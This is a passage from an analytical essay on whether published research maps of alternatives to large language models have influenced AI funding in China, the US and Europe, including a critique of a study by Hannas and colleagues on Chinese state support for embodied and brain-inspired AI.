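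They disagree about the remedy, as their Western counterparts do. Tang Jie, who founded Zhipu, a leading developer of language models, thinks scaling still has a long way to go but that human-level AI will also need some form of embodiment. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, considers large models a dead end, and compares China's progress with them to climbing Everest when the goal is the moon. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is building a system from spiking neural networks. Tang's doubts are perhaps the most telling, because he has built his career on the technology he criticises, whereas Zhu and Zeng lead work on alternatives.

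Hannas and colleagues base their claim of state support mainly on three official statements:

- In May 2023 Beijing's city government called for "exploring new paths" to general AI, including embodied and brain-inspired AI.
- In March 2024 a senior science official, Wu Zhaohui, said that China must explore several routes, among them embodied AI, groups of cooperating systems, and combinations of people and machines.
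- In April 2024 Beijing's Haidian district, home to more than 1,300 AI companies, published a three-year plan for embodied AI.

These statements show that officials take the alternatives seriously, but not how much they spend on them. The study gives no budget for any alternative. In the relevant part of Beijing's 2023 measures, four of the five items concern language models, and the last concerns new paths. More than 90 of the companies in Haidian were developing large models.

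The study's review of research papers adds less than it seems to. Hannas and colleagues searched for papers that mention both general AI and language models, kept 63, and highlighted 24 as examples of work on the models' shortcomings. Some of the 24 describe alternatives, such as spiking networks. Others improve language models, for instance by fine-tuning them more efficiently, and one is about using ChatGPT in economics. This selection can show that such research exists, but not what share of Chinese research it represents.

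Comparing the two countries is even harder because Hannas and colleagues mostly contrast the Chinese government's plans with American companies' spending. A fair comparison would match governments with governments and companies with companies, since the US government also funds research on alternatives and Chinese companies also build language models.

Hannas and colleagues suggest that China, which now makes at least 75% of the world's solar panels, could repeat that success. But solar panels already worked when China began to invest heavily, and the task was to make them better and cheaper. Nobody yet knows which alternative to language models will work, if any.

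The study recommends that the US government support a wider range of approaches. One co-author, the neuroscientist Maximilian Riesenhuber, does research that could contribute to neuromorphic AI, so the study raises the same question about a possible conflict of interest as the CCC paper, though to a lesser degree.

A more recent Chinese article shows that the debate has reached the general press. Shu Yong's *AI之问* (2026), published in the newspaper Guangxi Daily, describes four routes beyond today's large models: world models, replacements for the transformer, small models that run on phones and other devices, and systems that learn from a body or a simulator or have physical laws built in. Shu is a member of China's national political advisory body and deputy head of a painting academy, not an AI researcher, and he does not discuss state budgets. Some of his examples are less of an alternative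 than he suggests, since developers make many of the small models by distilling large ones.

Shu's most interesting example is a spiking language model from Zeng's institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. Shu writes that it performs about as well as mainstream models with roughly 2% of their training data, and that it runs on Chinese-made graphics processors. So a state institute has built at least one of the alternatives officials called for. If the 2% figure is right, the model would easily pass SPRIND's tenfold test for data efficiency. But Shu doesn't say whether the figure includes the data used to train any existing model the researchers may have started from.

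### Have maps changed what gets funded?

These cases offer no evidence that a published map changed what anyone funded. SPRIND announced its challenge five months after the CCC paper appeared, and some of the challenge's directions match the paper's. But SPRIND's announcement cites Europe's dependence on foreign models and mentions no map. SPRIND and the CCC could easily have drawn on the same research independently.

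The Chinese plans came before the CCC paper. Wu's 2024 list already included areas closely related to embodied, multi-agent and human-centred AI, and Beijing had named brain-inspired AI in 2023. Chinese scientists may have influenced those plans, but the order of events doesn't show whether they did. Huang Tiejun, who founded a leading AI institute in Beijing, described three routes to general AI (large models, embodied models and brain emulation) in an article published two weeks after the city released its measures.

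Better evidence that maps influence funding would be a call for proposals that cites a map as its reason for including a pathway, or a budget for a pathway that funders had ignored until it appeared on a map. Funding for quantum AI would tell us little, because governments fund quantum computers for many other reasons. A new American programme to build social understanding into AI from the start would be stronger evidence, since Jensen and colleagues say researchers have rarely tried this.
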